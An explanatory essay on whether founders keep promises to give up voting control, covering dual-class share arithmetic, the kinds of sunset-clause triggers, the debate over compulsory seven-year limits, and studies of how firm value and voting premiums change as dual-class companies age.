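# Time-Limited Founder Control: Whether Promises to Give Up Power Are Kept

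## Founder control and the promise to end it

Founder control means that the people who started an organisation keep the power to make its decisions after others have put in most of the money. Some founders ask for control only while the organisation is young and promise to give it up later, on a fixed date or when a stated event occurs. Elon Musk made such a request in 2017, when he sought "initial control" of the AI developer OpenAI. What makes founders keep such a promise when it falls due, given that they then have the power to break it and may no longer want to give up control?

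Listed companies provide the most evidence because their founders put the terms for giving up control in public documents, and some of the dates have since arrived. Understanding this evidence requires a little company law and some arithmetic.

### Shares, votes and boards

A company divides its ownership into shares, each of which carries a claim on the profits and, usually, a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has adopted another rule. Someone with more than half of the votes can normally fill every contested seat.

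Each share carries one vote by default, but the company's founding document, its charter, may provide for more or fewer. Delaware calls this document the certificate of incorporation. The kind of founder control discussed here depends on charters that depart from this default.

Founder control matters most when a company goes public. A young company usually belongs to its founders, some employees and a few venture capital funds, which invest in new firms. In an initial public offering, or IPO, the company sells shares to anyone who wants them and lists them on a stock exchange. If each share carries one vote, outside shareholders can then outvote founders who own less than half, and an outsider can buy enough shares to replace the board. Founders once had to accept some of this risk to raise money. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes how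 venture capital changed that: private funds now supply much of the money before the IPO, which mainly lets them sell their shares.

Founders can keep control by writing unequal voting rights into the company's charter before selling shares to the public. *Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Solomon, 2023) defines a dual-class structure as one in which a company issues two or more classes of shares with identical economic rights but different voting rights. Insiders keep the high-vote shares, which often carry ten votes each, and the public buys low-vote shares with one. Some companies have given insiders up to 100 votes per share, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold the public shares with no vote. The New York Stock Exchange barred such companies from 1926 to 1986. Family firms and newspaper publishers used the structure on other exchanges, and Google's 2004 offering made it popular with technology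 founders. In the first half of 2021, almost a quarter of newly public American companies had a dual-class structure.

### How small a stake can carry a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder casts 10f votes for every 1 − f votes that the others cast, so

vote share = 10f / (10f + 1 − f).

If a founder holds a fraction f of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the rest, with one vote each, the founder has a majority when 10f is greater than 1 − f, that is, when f is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) give the same result in whole shares in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*. In a company with 1,000 shares, a founder with 91 ten-vote shares has 910 votes, and the public, with the other 909 shares, has 909.

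A founder who owns 20% of the company, in shares with ten votes each against one for all other shares, has 2 / 2.8 of the votes, or about 71%. If she sells half of her stake, she still has 1 / 1.9, or about 53%, and can elect the whole board. With n votes per share instead of ten, she needs more than 1/(n + 1) of the company to keep a majority of the votes. The ride-hailing company Lyft and the image-sharing site Pinterest both went public with a ratio of twenty to one, for which the threshold is about 4.8%.

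The formula assumes that only the founder holds high-vote shares, which is seldom true at the time of an offering. Early investors and employees often hold them too. But these shares commonly turn into one-vote shares when their owners sell, so the founder's portion of the votes can rise without the founder buying anything. For example, a company might have 1,000 shares, including 100 ten-vote shares held by the founder and another 100 held by early investors. The founder starts with 1,000 votes out of 2,800, or 36%. After the early investors sell all their shares, the founder has 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned buyers of this effect in their 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*. They and their chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes after the offering, and Page wrote that the founders' control was likely to increase as shares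 changed hands.

A controller is a person or group whose votes decide most shareholder matters. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the charters of 122 American companies that had controllers in 2017 and found that over 80% would have let the controller cut their stake below a tenth of the shares and keep control.

### The case for founder control and the case against

Google's founders gave the usual reasons for keeping control. They wrote that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations. They wanted to be free to back risky projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and to make Google hard to take over. They also acknowledged that new investors would share fully in the company's economic future but have little influence over its strategy.

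*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) makes the main academic defence of founder control on similar grounds. An entrepreneur may sincerely believe that her plan will beat the market but be unable to prove it to outsiders. When results are poor, investors cannot tell whether the cause is a bad plan, a lazy founder or bad luck, and they may stop the project too early. Control lets the founder continue despite their doubts. Goshen and Hamdani use the example of Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted cars to sell at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the company down. At his second company, the investors replaced him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great successes of American business. But the second company also prospered without him, under the name Cadillac,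 which weakens the example, as Goshen and Hamdani concede in a footnote.

The objection to founder control is that a founder with most of the votes and little of the stock risks mostly other people's money. Bebchuk and Kastiel compare such a founder with a manager and a majority owner. The manager of a company with scattered shareholders owns little of it, but they can remove him. A majority owner can't be removed, but she bears most of the losses from her own mistakes. A founder with a tenth of the shares and a majority of the votes can't be removed and bears only a tenth of the losses from his.

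They illustrate the danger with a decision that brings the controller $100 million in private benefits, meaning gains that the other shareholders do not share, such as a favourable deal with another of her businesses or the prestige of running a larger company. If she owns 25% of the company, she bears a quarter of any loss, so she gains as long as the company loses less than $400 million. If she owns 5%, she gains as long as the loss is below $2 billion. In general, a controller with private benefits B and a stake f gains from any decision that costs the company less than B/f. The smallest stake that gives control through ten-vote shares is one-eleventh, which raises that limit to eleven times B.

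None of this proves that founders with small stakes make such decisions, but Bebchuk and Kastiel cite several studies suggesting that they do. In one, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that American dual-class companies were worth more where insiders had a larger claim on the profits and less where insiders had more of the votes. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, judge the overall evidence on dual-class companies inconclusive. One difficulty is that companies choose their own structure, so those that choose unequal votes may have differed from the rest to begin with.

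### The commitment problem

If founder control is most useful early on, a limit on its duration might satisfy both camps. A sunset clause is a charter term that converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones on a set date or after a set event, so that every share then has an equal vote. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) propose a fixed term of, for example, ten or fifteen years. They illustrate the need for one with Viacom, the American media company. Its controller, Sumner Redstone, was one of the most successful men in Hollywood when the company adopted two classes of shares in 1990. By 2016 he was 93 and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently, but investors with about 90% of the stock could do nothing about his control.

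A founder's promise to give up control is hard to believe when everyone can see that she will later gain by breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem. At the offering, she wants investors to pay a good price, and giving up votes in ten years matters little to her. Ten years later, the investors have already paid, and she weighs the loss of control against what she would get for giving it up. Even if equal votes would make the whole company more valuable, she would receive only her fraction of the increase but bear the entire loss of her private benefits. If she held 10% of the shares and had private benefits worth $100 million, she would be better off keeping control unless equal votes added more than $1 billion to the company's value.

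A founder who breaks her promise to give up control may have meant it at the offering but face a different choice now. Investors who foresee that choice will trust the promise less and pay less for the shares, even when the founder would have kept her word. A founder who wants a better price therefore has a reason to bind herself in advance.

Investors have a commitment problem too, which helps explain why founders ask for control. Investors can promise at the start to be patient, but a founder can't hold them to it after two bad years. Ford's first two companies show what can happen when investors lose patience. A founder with control doesn't have to depend on their patience, but they must then trust the founder to be willing to leave.

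### Five parts of a promise to hand over power

How strongly a promise to give up control binds a founder depends on what triggers the handover, who receives control, how the terms can be changed, who enforces them, and what the founder gains by staying.

The *trigger* is the date or event that ends the founder's control. Winden (2018), in *Sunrise, Sunset*, catalogued the clauses of 139 American dual-class companies, whose triggers include the passage of time, the founder's death and the sale of the founder's shares. A calendar date leaves little to argue about, but if a founder promises to step back "when the company is ready", someone has to decide when that is. If the founder decides, the promise limits their control very little.

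The *recipient* is whoever gets the power next. In a company with a sunset clause, that is the shareholders. They already own their shares, and once all shares carry equal votes, they can use their new power at the next annual meeting without the founder's help. A promise to hand over to a council or public body that doesn't exist yet is weaker, because the founder can delay the handover by not setting up that body, and until it exists no one has a clear right to complain.

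The rule for changing the terms makes a charter less solid than it looks. An Open Casebook chapter on Delaware law compares the charter to a constitution that its members can amend, not a "forever" contract. Under the Delaware Code's section *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first propose the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must then approve it. A controller has that majority and elects the board, so without further protection, the person who made the promise can also change it.

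The same law offers two protections. First, holders of one class of shares get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that class's "powers, preferences, or special rights." Judges have read those words narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox Corporation, the Delaware Supreme Court denied holders of non-voting shares a separate vote on an amendment that shielded the company's officers from some claims for damages. Founders can choose to add the second protection. If a charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only that larger vote can remove the requirement. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let a dual-class structure outlive its term only if a majority of the shareholders with no tie to the controller agreed.

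The *enforcer* is whoever can compel the handover if the founder refuses. For Delaware companies this is mainly the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. A founder who had lost her majority could not stay in control just by never calling an election, because any shareholder or director can ask the court to order a meeting if the company fails to hold its annual meeting within 30 days after the date set for it, or within 13 months after the last one if no date was set. The courts are harder to predict when shareholders challenge a founder's decisions. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), they have alternated between deferring to founders' business judgement and reviewing whether their dealings were entirely fair. A court can also enforce only the terms in force at the time, so if the founder has lawfully amended the sunset clause, it may no longer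 be able to enforce the original promise.

No charter states *what the holder gains by staying*. The gains include salary, prestige and deals with the founder's other businesses, but the founder's belief in the project is also a reason to stay. Page and Brin wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world and that its voting structure helped ensure the company would meet it. A founder who thinks this way may value control more than any rise in the share price. If she still believes in the plan when her control is due to end, she has much the same reason to keep control as she had at the offering, and she can ask for more time in good faith.

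## Which events end founder control

A founder who still believes in her plan can usually find a good reason to stay, so a sunset clause protects investors only if something other than her own judgement triggers it. Winden sorted the triggers in the 139 charters he studied into six kinds: a date, the dilution of the high-vote shares, the founder's sale of those shares, her death or incapacity, her departure from the company, and the transfer of her shares to someone else. Many charters combined several. But 74 of the companies (53%) had no clause that could work in practice, because their charters contained none, set the threshold so low that it hardly mattered, or let founders pass their extra votes to their families.

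### A fixed date

Winden found that 25 companies had time-based sunsets, which take effect a set number of years after the offering. The terms ran from five to 28 years and were most often seven or ten. Of the 72 companies that listed between 2010 and 2017, 23 had a time-based sunset, compared with two of the 67 that listed earlier.

A charter amendment can postpone any of the six triggers if shareholders approve it. A founder needs one to postpone a fixed date, because working longer or keeping her shares won't change it. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) reports that The Trade Desk and Wise won approval for extensions by bundling them with unrelated proposals.

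Some companies wrote the delay into their charters from the start. Ironwood Pharmaceuticals' high-vote shares would convert eight years after its 2010 listing if they made up a small enough part of the company by then, and after 28 years otherwise. RingCentral, a business telephone company, had a seven-year limit, but a holder who still owned at least half of her original high-vote shares could keep the extra votes after that. Pinterest later adopted a similar term, according to Fisch and Solomon. Under such a clause, a founder who doesn't sell can keep control for as long as she likes, despite the nominal seven-year limit.

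### Dilution

A dilution trigger takes effect when the high-vote shares fall below a set fraction of all shares. This can happen when holders convert and sell their high-vote shares, or when the company issues more one-vote shares to raise money, pay employees or buy other businesses. Winden found the clause at 48 companies, and just over half of them set the threshold at 10%.

How much a threshold takes from the founder depends on the number of votes per share. Suppose she owns all the high-vote shares and no others. If each carries n votes and the threshold is a fraction t of all shares, then as she reaches it she has

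vote share = nt / (nt + 1 − t).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, she has 52.6% of the votes (1 / 1.9) when she owns 10% of the shares. A clause that converts her shares to one vote each below 10% ends her majority only slightly early, because she would otherwise lose it at 9.1%. In a company with 1,000 shares, her shares convert when she goes from 100 to 99, whereas without the clause she would keep her majority until she reached 90.

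The conversion still matters, because a founder with just under 9.1% of the shares would otherwise have almost half of the votes. That is usually enough to win when the other shareholders are scattered and some of them don't vote. After conversion, she has less than 10% of the votes.

A founder with ten-vote shares loses her majority long before her stake falls to a 5% threshold, when she has 0.5 / 1.45, or 34.5%, of the votes. With twenty votes per share, she still has 51.3% of the votes at a 5% threshold and 69% at a 10% threshold.

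| Votes per founder share | Stake at which she loses her majority | Her votes at a 5% threshold | Her votes at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 34.5% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 51.3% | 69.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 84.0% | 91.7% |

A rule that ends a founder's control when she holds less than 10% of the shares restrains her most when each of her shares carries many votes. The ticket reseller StubHub listed in 2025 with 100-vote shares, and its chief executive had nearly 90% of the votes with 11% of the shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *StubHub founder's 100-to-1 super-voting rights* (2025). Without a threshold, a founder in that position could sell down to about 1% of the shares and keep a majority of the votes, but with a 10% threshold she could sell very little before losing control.

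The founder can delay dilution by keeping her shares, and a board that she elects can delay it by issuing fewer new ones. Winden objects that this may lead a company to pass up money or acquisitions it needs. Other holders also affect the timing, because most of these clauses count all high-vote shares, not just the founder's. At the review site Yelp, the high-vote class fell below 10% in 2016 and all shares became equal in voting power, three years before the company's seven-year limit. Eight companies instead counted only the stake of the founder or controller, with thresholds from 5% to 25%.

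### Divestment

A divestment trigger depends on how many high-vote shares remain compared with an earlier number, so issuing new one-vote shares does not affect it. Nineteen companies in Winden's sample had one. Some set a minimum for the whole class, which was 47.5% of the high-vote shares then in existence at Ford and less than 1% at the property company Forest City. Others set a minimum for the share of the original holding that the founder had kept, which was 30% at Snap.

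This trigger counts only sales, so the founder decides whether and when to set it off. She may also lose her majority of the votes before it takes effect. If she starts with 20% of the company in ten-vote shares, all other shares carry one vote, and the threshold is 30% of her original holding, she can sell until she owns 6% of the company and has only 39% of the votes. A 50% threshold would take effect when she owned 10% of the company, just before she lost her majority.

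Winden nevertheless prefers divestment to dilution as the trigger for ending founder control. He argues that a founder who sells shares to diversify her investments shows less commitment to the plan that justified her control, while a founder whose stake shrinks because the company is growing does not. Divestment is a fair test of commitment, but it would leave a founder in charge if she remained fully committed to a failing plan.

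### Death and incapacity

Only two of the 44 companies that listed before 2000 ended a holder's extra votes at death. Among those that listed from 2010 to 2017, 57% ended them at death or incapacity, which brought the total to 48 companies. Under the newer charters, when a holder dies, her shares usually convert at once, or after nine months if she was a founder.

Most of these clauses convert only the dead person's shares, which can give the remaining holders of high-vote shares more power. Suppose two founders each own 100 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes per share, and the public owns the other 800, with one vote per share. When one founder dies and her shares convert to one vote each, the survivor goes from 36% of the votes to 53% and controls the company alone. Eight companies avoided this by converting every high-vote share when the founder died.

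Founders can prepare for death, so a clause that it triggers may not end their control. At Castlight Health, a health software company, shares that a holder had transferred before dying kept their votes. At Inovalon, another health technology company, the clause on death covered only high-vote shares acquired after the offering, so it left out those that gave the founder control. Incapacity is harder to establish than death. Charters usually define it as legal incapacity, and a dispute over it may have to go to court, as happened with Sumner Redstone at Viacom.

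### Departure from the company

Only three companies in the sample would end the founder's extra votes when the founder stopped running the business. At the investment bank Moelis & Company, founder Kenneth Moelis would lose his ten votes per share if he were convicted of certain crimes or if the company fired him for breaking a promise to "devote his primary business time and effort" to it. At the car-shopping site CarGurus and the investment firm Hamilton Lane, control would end when the founders voluntarily gave up all their jobs and board seats.

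The CarGurus and Hamilton Lane version leaves the timing to the founders, who can retire from daily work and keep a board seat. Under the Moelis version, the company can end the founder's control by dismissing him, but he elects the board that would have to do it. A clause Facebook proposed in 2016 shows how much protection a founder can build in. Mark Zuckerberg would have lost his extra votes if he resigned or the board dismissed him for cause. However, "cause" covered only deliberate acts that clearly harmed the company, and he would have had 60 days' notice and a hearing. Facebook withdrew the proposal in 2017 after shareholders sued over the wider share plan that contained it.

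### Transfer

A transfer trigger converts high-vote shares when their owner sells them or gives them away. It stops a founder from selling control to a stranger or leaving it to her children, but it does not end her control while she keeps her shares. Her control may even grow as early investors sell their high-vote shares.

In Winden's sample, 48 companies let holders pass on high-vote shares freely, and the other 91 restricted transfers. Google changed the usual practice in 2004. Its founders' shares would convert to low-vote shares if they went to relatives, and a founder could put them in a trust only if he kept sole power to vote and sell them. Of the 84 companies that listed after Google, only 14 allowed free transfer. But exceptions have weakened many of these restrictions. Facebook's 2012 charter let holders give high-vote shares to family members and charities without the shares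 losing their extra votes, and the recipients could keep those votes after the giver died.

### How common time limits are now

Unequal voting rights have become more common since Winden's study. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) found that about 35% of American companies that went public in 2025 had them, up from about 10% in 2000. Sunset clauses have also become more common, but few meet the standard set by large investors.

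The seven-year limit comes from the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include public pension funds. The Council prefers one vote per share from the start, but accepts unequal votes if they end within seven years of a company's initial public offering. The Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, which several British and American pension funds founded in 2022, asks for the same limit (Brown, 2025, *The Dual-Class Dilemma and the Sunset-Clause Solution*).

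Minerva, which advises investors on how to vote, looked at 259 American dual-class companies in 2025. *Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) quotes its results: almost four-fifths had some kind of sunset clause and 120 had a dilution trigger, but only 24 had a time limit. It then says that only six of the time limits took effect within seven years and 28 took longer, which adds up to 34 rather than 24. Even if 34 is correct, about 13% of the companies had a time limit.

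ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures* found the same gap in earlier data on the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. Among dual-class companies outside the S&P 1500, which combines the main S&P indexes, the proportion with a sunset clause rose from 30.9% in 2015 to 68.1% in 2022. Only about one in ten of those clauses met the seven-year standard, and none in the S&P 1500 did. Most of the smaller companies' clauses took effect when the founder left management or the board, a trigger that Winden had found at only three companies a few years earlier.

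Time limits were more common in Winden's sample (18%) than in Minerva's (9%), but this doesn't show that they have become less popular. The two samples differ, and a company drops out of the count once its time limit takes effect, while companies with permanent control stay in. Any count of existing dual-class companies therefore understates how many founders accepted a time limit.

### The dispute over compulsory limits

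In October 2018 the Council asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to refuse new dual-class companies unless their charters ended the dual-class structure within seven years. Under the proposal, shareholders could extend the structure by up to seven years at a time if a majority of each class approved, with one vote per share. Nasdaq had proposed a ten-year limit in 1985 but never adopted it. American companies can still choose whether to have a sunset clause, but Minerva Analytics lists Japan, Hong Kong and India among the places that require one.

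The Council relied on Bebchuk and Kastiel, who argue that the case for founder control weakens over time, as a founder's advantage over other possible leaders fades and her stake shrinks. They add that a founder would gain too little from equal votes to give up control voluntarily when she should. Adams and Ferreira report that a 2024 study of company values by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste also supports time limits of at least seven years.

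Winden replies that dual-class structures often end even when no deadline is set. Of 43 companies that adopted one between the early 1960s and 1984, only eight were still listed with unequal votes when he wrote, more than thirty years after the last adoption. That count offers little reassurance to investors who want a say by the tenth year.

The two sides also disagree about a comparison with private equity funds, which buy and improve companies. Investors let the managers of these funds operate freely for about ten years, and Bebchuk and Kastiel take this as a sign that investors see good management as temporary. Winden points out that fund investors can't easily leave early, while shareholders can sell at any time. Also, when a fund ends, its investors get their money back rather than the power to replace the manager. But a shareholder who sells gets a price that already reflects any harm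 the founder is expected to do, so the right to sell protects her less than Winden suggests.

Fisch and Solomon, who take no position on whether dual-class structures are good, object that any fixed date for ending founder control is arbitrary. Workday, a business software company, went public in 2012 with a twenty-year limit. Its founders were 71 and 46 at the time and would be 91 and 66 when the limit took effect. Even five years may be too long if a founder's plan is bad from the start, while a company developing a cancer drug may need more than seven, since such a drug can take six to fifteen years to reach the market.

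The Council's answer is the extension vote, which lets shareholders keep a founder who is still doing well. Fisch and Solomon doubt that the vote would be used properly, because shareholders gain control by voting no and so have a reason to do so even when the founder deserves more time. And if shareholders couldn't judge her plan at the offering, which was the reason for giving her control, they may be no better at judging it seven years later. Fisch and Solomon accept that shareholders will have seen her results by then, but say that past results are a poor guide to her next idea. Still, shareholders who own most of the company would bear most of the loss if they wrongly removed her, whereas a founder with a tenth of the shares who alone decided to stay would bear far less of the loss if she was wrong.

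A deadline may also change how the founder behaves before it arrives. Fisch and Solomon call it a "sharp cliff", a phrase they borrow from the law professor John Coffee. As the date approaches, a founder may take excessive risks or become too cautious, move good opportunities to her other businesses, or sell the company on terms that favour her. Sharfman (2019), in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*, adds that an extension vote would lead her to work on keeping her votes instead of pursuing her plan. These are predictions, since the Council had recorded only three expired time limits by 2018. A founder with permanent control can also favour her other businesses, and can do so indefinitely. The argument against deadlines therefore depends on whether the harm they add before the date exceeds the harm they prevent after it, and nobody had the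 evidence to settle that.

Sharfman worries mainly that a time limit would end founder control too early at a few exceptional companies. He cites research by Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor, who found that the best 4% of listed companies accounted for the American stock market's entire gain over Treasury bills since 1926. If founder control helps produce even one such company, ending it early could cost investors more than they lose from many founders who stay too long. Sharfman names four companies among Bessembinder's top fifty that had unequal votes and no time limit: Alphabet, Facebook, Berkshire Hathaway and Comcast. He concedes that founders' advantages can fade and that some founders will resist equal votes after that.

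But four successes don't show that a time limit would have prevented them. With equal votes, shareholders could have removed those founders, but investors who were growing rich had little reason to do so. Sharfman's own example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion. Critics attacked the deal, and Facebook's shares fell 54% in the first four months of trading, yet by 2019 Instagram was worth an estimated $100 billion or more. A seven-year limit would have protected Zuckerberg until 2019, so the example supports founder control in the early years but gives little support for making it permanent.

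Fisch and Solomon would rather companies develop triggers based on events that weaken the case for control, such as a founder's death, departure or a large fall in her stake. They don't want to make these triggers compulsory either, and admit that the triggers' costs and benefits are untested. Such triggers fit the reasons for ending control better than a date, but a founder can put off most of them by keeping her shares and her seat on the board.

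Winden suggests that founder control could end if revenue, profit or the share price remained below its level at the offering for two or three years. A founder couldn't avoid this just by staying on, but she could still influence the outcome, because the person running a company can manage its results to pass a test. Winden acknowledges this risk.

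## How the value of control changes as a company ages

A founder who promises at the offering to give up control in ten years has to guess what control will be worth to her then. The company will probably be larger, she will own less of it, and other people may be able to run it as well as she can. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that these changes make founder control worse for the other shareholders and make the founder less willing to end it.

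In a young company, much of the value may depend on ideas that only the founder can carry out. As the company grows, she completes her plan or events make it obsolete, and she may have no special talent for managing a large organisation. She also usually sells shares to spread her wealth, so she bears less of any loss that she causes. But as long as she keeps voting control, she can enjoy the same private benefits, such as salary and status, with 10% of the shares as with 30%.

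As a founder's stake shrinks, equal voting rights must add more to the company's value before she would gain by agreeing to them. If she has a 30% stake and private benefits of control worth $60 million, equal voting rights would have to add more than $200 million. After she sells down to 6%, they would have to add more than $1 billion.

Insiders' stakes shrink after an offering. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) tracks American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. Insiders at dual-class companies held 43.8% of the shares at the end of the first year and 35% about three years later. Their share of the votes fell by less, so the gap between their percentages of the votes and of the shares widened from 14.7 points to 19.5, and reached 22.7 by the end of the eighth year. Many companies left the sample, which could distort the averages.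 But the same thing happened at the 251 companies with complete records for the first five years, where insiders' stakes fell from 47.5% to 34.1% and the gap grew from 17.8 points to 20.4.

### What investors pay for votes

Private benefits are hard to observe, but share prices give a clue. Some companies list both their high-vote and their low-vote shares, and the voting premium is the extra price that buyers pay for the high-vote ones. Researchers usually calculate it as

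voting premium = (H − L) / (L − rH),

where H and L are the prices of the high-vote and low-vote shares, and r is the low-vote share's votes divided by the high-vote share's. The result is the value of a high-vote share's votes as a fraction of the value of its claim on profits. If a ten-vote share costs $21 and a one-vote share costs $20, the premium is 1 / 17.9, or 5.6%.

*Sticking around Too Long* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) covers 920 American dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015, 104 of which had both share classes publicly traded. The shares with more votes traded at an average premium of about 4.2%. This premium was 3.8 percentage points higher at companies that had been public for at least 12 years than at younger ones, after adjusting for company size, trading volume and the likelihood of a takeover. It was also higher at companies with slow sales growth.

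Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) replaced that paper with *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, a larger study of 1,151 companies up to 2022. They again found that the premium rose with age. When they followed the same companies over time, the premium was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of the age range than in the youngest. The average premium was 5.1%.

These results suggest that control becomes more valuable to the person who holds it, but they come from a small and unusual group. Only 114 companies in the newer study had usable prices for both classes, because most founders keep their high-vote shares off the market. The premium on high-vote shares also depends on whether investors expect a fight for control, which would make votes worth more. Someone who buys a few of these shares doesn't get the founder's job or status, so the premium measures the founder's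 private benefits only indirectly.

### What founder control does to a company's value

Researchers often measure a company's value by Tobin's q, the market value of its capital divided by the value in its accounts. Cremers and colleagues describe the effect of founder control on q as a benefit minus a cost:

q with founder control = q with equal votes + benefit of protecting the founder − cost of her private benefits.

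If the benefit shrinks and the cost grows, founder control could raise a company's value at first and lower it later.

Estimates of how the value of control changes with age depend heavily on which companies are compared. When Cremers and colleagues compared 695 dual-class companies with all 7,582 companies that had listed with equal votes, the dual-class companies had a lower average q at every age. But they were also larger and older when they listed, and more common in some industries than in others, so the researchers paired 563 of them with similar equal-vote companies. The two companies in each pair were in the same industry and had listed within two years of each other, and neither had more than twice the other's assets. If several equal-vote companies qualified, the researchers chose the one with the closest profitability.

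At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies in these pairs had an average q of 3.20, a 14% premium over their partners' 2.81. The premium had disappeared by about the fifth year, and by the seventh the dual-class companies were worth less. After adjustments for other differences, their q was 0.32 higher in the first year and 0.23 lower from the ninth year on. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only from the ninth year, so these results only loosely support a limit of exactly seven years.

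The early premium was largest where a founder still held a top post, and it came mainly from founders aged 49 or younger. In the first six years, their companies' q was about 0.57 higher than that of equal-vote companies without a founder in charge, but this advantage then fell by 1.13. This fits the idea that control protects a founder while her plan still matters.

However, the later fall may be due as much to the founders themselves as to their votes. By the seventh and eighth years, q had fallen by 0.59 at equal-vote companies with a founder in a top post, relative to companies without one, and by 1.06 at dual-class companies with such a founder. More than half of the decline at dual-class companies could therefore reflect founders poorly suited to running mature companies, though Cremers and colleagues call this calculation preliminary.

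They also found that q fell by about 0.5, relative to equal-vote companies, at dual-class companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and ownership had widened since the first year. Where the gap had not widened, q fell by about 0.2, too little to rule out chance. This supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's claim that founder control becomes more costly as the founder's stake shrinks.

Kim and colleagues studied companies that changed their voting structure, rather than comparing companies whose structures had always differed. Their sample included 186 companies that adopted unequal votes and 224 that moved to equal ones. For each group, they compared the change in q with the change over the same years at companies that kept their structure.

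When companies adopted unequal votes, their q rose by 0.21 that year relative to companies that didn't. It stayed higher for about five years, then declined, and after ten years the difference had almost vanished. This matches the rise and fall that Cremers and colleagues found, but without a clear discount at the end. In a simpler comparison by age, Kim and colleagues found that dual-class companies had a higher q for most of their first decade, and that the gap became clearly negative only around the fiftieth year. The advantage fades in all of these studies, but they differ on when founder control begins to do harm.

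Two studies of innovation reached opposite conclusions. In 2019, Kim and Michaely reported that as companies aged, those with dual-class shares produced fewer and less influential patents than those with equal votes. In 2026, Kim and colleagues found that citations to a company's patents rose after it adopted unequal votes and were still higher a decade later. The newer study used a different method and better data. The main patent database had left out many dual-class companies because its compilers dropped patents that matched more than one class of shares. Kim and colleagues filled those gaps from another source.

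The two research teams disagree about what happens to a company's value when founder control ends. Kim and colleagues found that companies that moved to equal votes lost value compared with those that kept unequal votes. The difference in q was about 0.67 four to seven years after the change and narrowed later. Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of the change, but they compared each company only with itself a year earlier. Kim and colleagues compared companies that made the change with other dual-class companies over a longer period. Their method gives a better idea of what would have happened without the change, but few companies were available for comparison, so their estimates are imprecise.

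The stock market's reaction suggests that the effect of unequal votes on a company's value depends on its age. Kim and colleagues measured share price changes, relative to the market, from three days before an announcement to three days after. When companies that had been public for 12 years or less announced a move to unequal votes, their shares gained 2.9%, while those of older companies lost about 0.6%. When companies announced a move to equal votes, the shares of older companies gained about 4.9% and those of younger ones hardly moved. An average across all ages can therefore hide a gain from ending founder control at older companies.

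### How a deadline might affect a founder's work

Kim and colleagues explain the early benefit of control with a mathematical model. A founder decides how much effort to put into projects that are valuable only inside her own company. If shareholders have equal votes, they can dismiss her once the work is done, and she loses her private benefits. Because she expects this, she works less. If she has permanent control, she knows she will keep those benefits, which grow with the company, so she works harder.

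In the model, the founder takes a growing fraction of the company's cash flow for herself. After t years, that fraction is

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt)),

where φ is the most she can ever take and τ measures how quickly she becomes entrenched. For example, with φ at 10% and τ at 0.2, she takes 1.8% after one year, 6.3% after five and 8.6% after ten. The cash flow is growing too, so the amount she would give up by leaving rises even faster. She never resigns voluntarily. The researchers assume this rise in private benefits rather than derive it, and they offer the rising voting premium as evidence for it.

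Kim and colleagues also found that when sales were weak, older dual-class companies adjusted their investment to their opportunities less than older equal-vote companies did. There was no such difference among younger companies. They take this as a sign that entrenched founders are reluctant to shrink their companies. But they measured opportunities by q, which founder control may affect, and this makes the comparison less reliable.

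If the model is right, a sunset clause gives a founder less reason to work hard, because she expects to lose her private benefits. Supporters of these clauses tend to overlook this drawback. As evidence, Kim and colleagues report that moving to equal votes had no clear effect on q at companies with a sunset clause, while q fell at companies without one. They infer that founders with sunset clauses had put in less effort, so their companies had less to lose. For companies with a fixed date, a simpler explanation is that investors knew the change was coming and had already allowed for it in the share price.

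### What selection can explain

Companies choose their own voting structure, and that choice could by itself produce the early premium and later decline. When investors are eager to buy into a promising company, its founder can demand more votes. If their enthusiasm later fades, the company's value will fall even if she runs it just as well as before. Cremers and colleagues accept that this could explain most of their results. They looked for signs of it in sales, but the difference in growth was not statistically significant. Over the first three years, sales grew by 41.9% a year at the dual-class companies and 39.9% at the companies they were paired with. Investors may still have expected the dual-class companies to grow faster later.

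Enthusiasm at the offering does not easily explain why value fell most at companies where the gap between votes and shares had widened. But the gap may have widened because insiders who expected a fall sold more of their shares.

Kim and colleagues' method removes some of these problems. Before companies changed their voting structure, their q had moved in step with the comparison group's, so they were not simply changing after a run of success. But a founder might still have sought more votes because she privately knew good results were coming.

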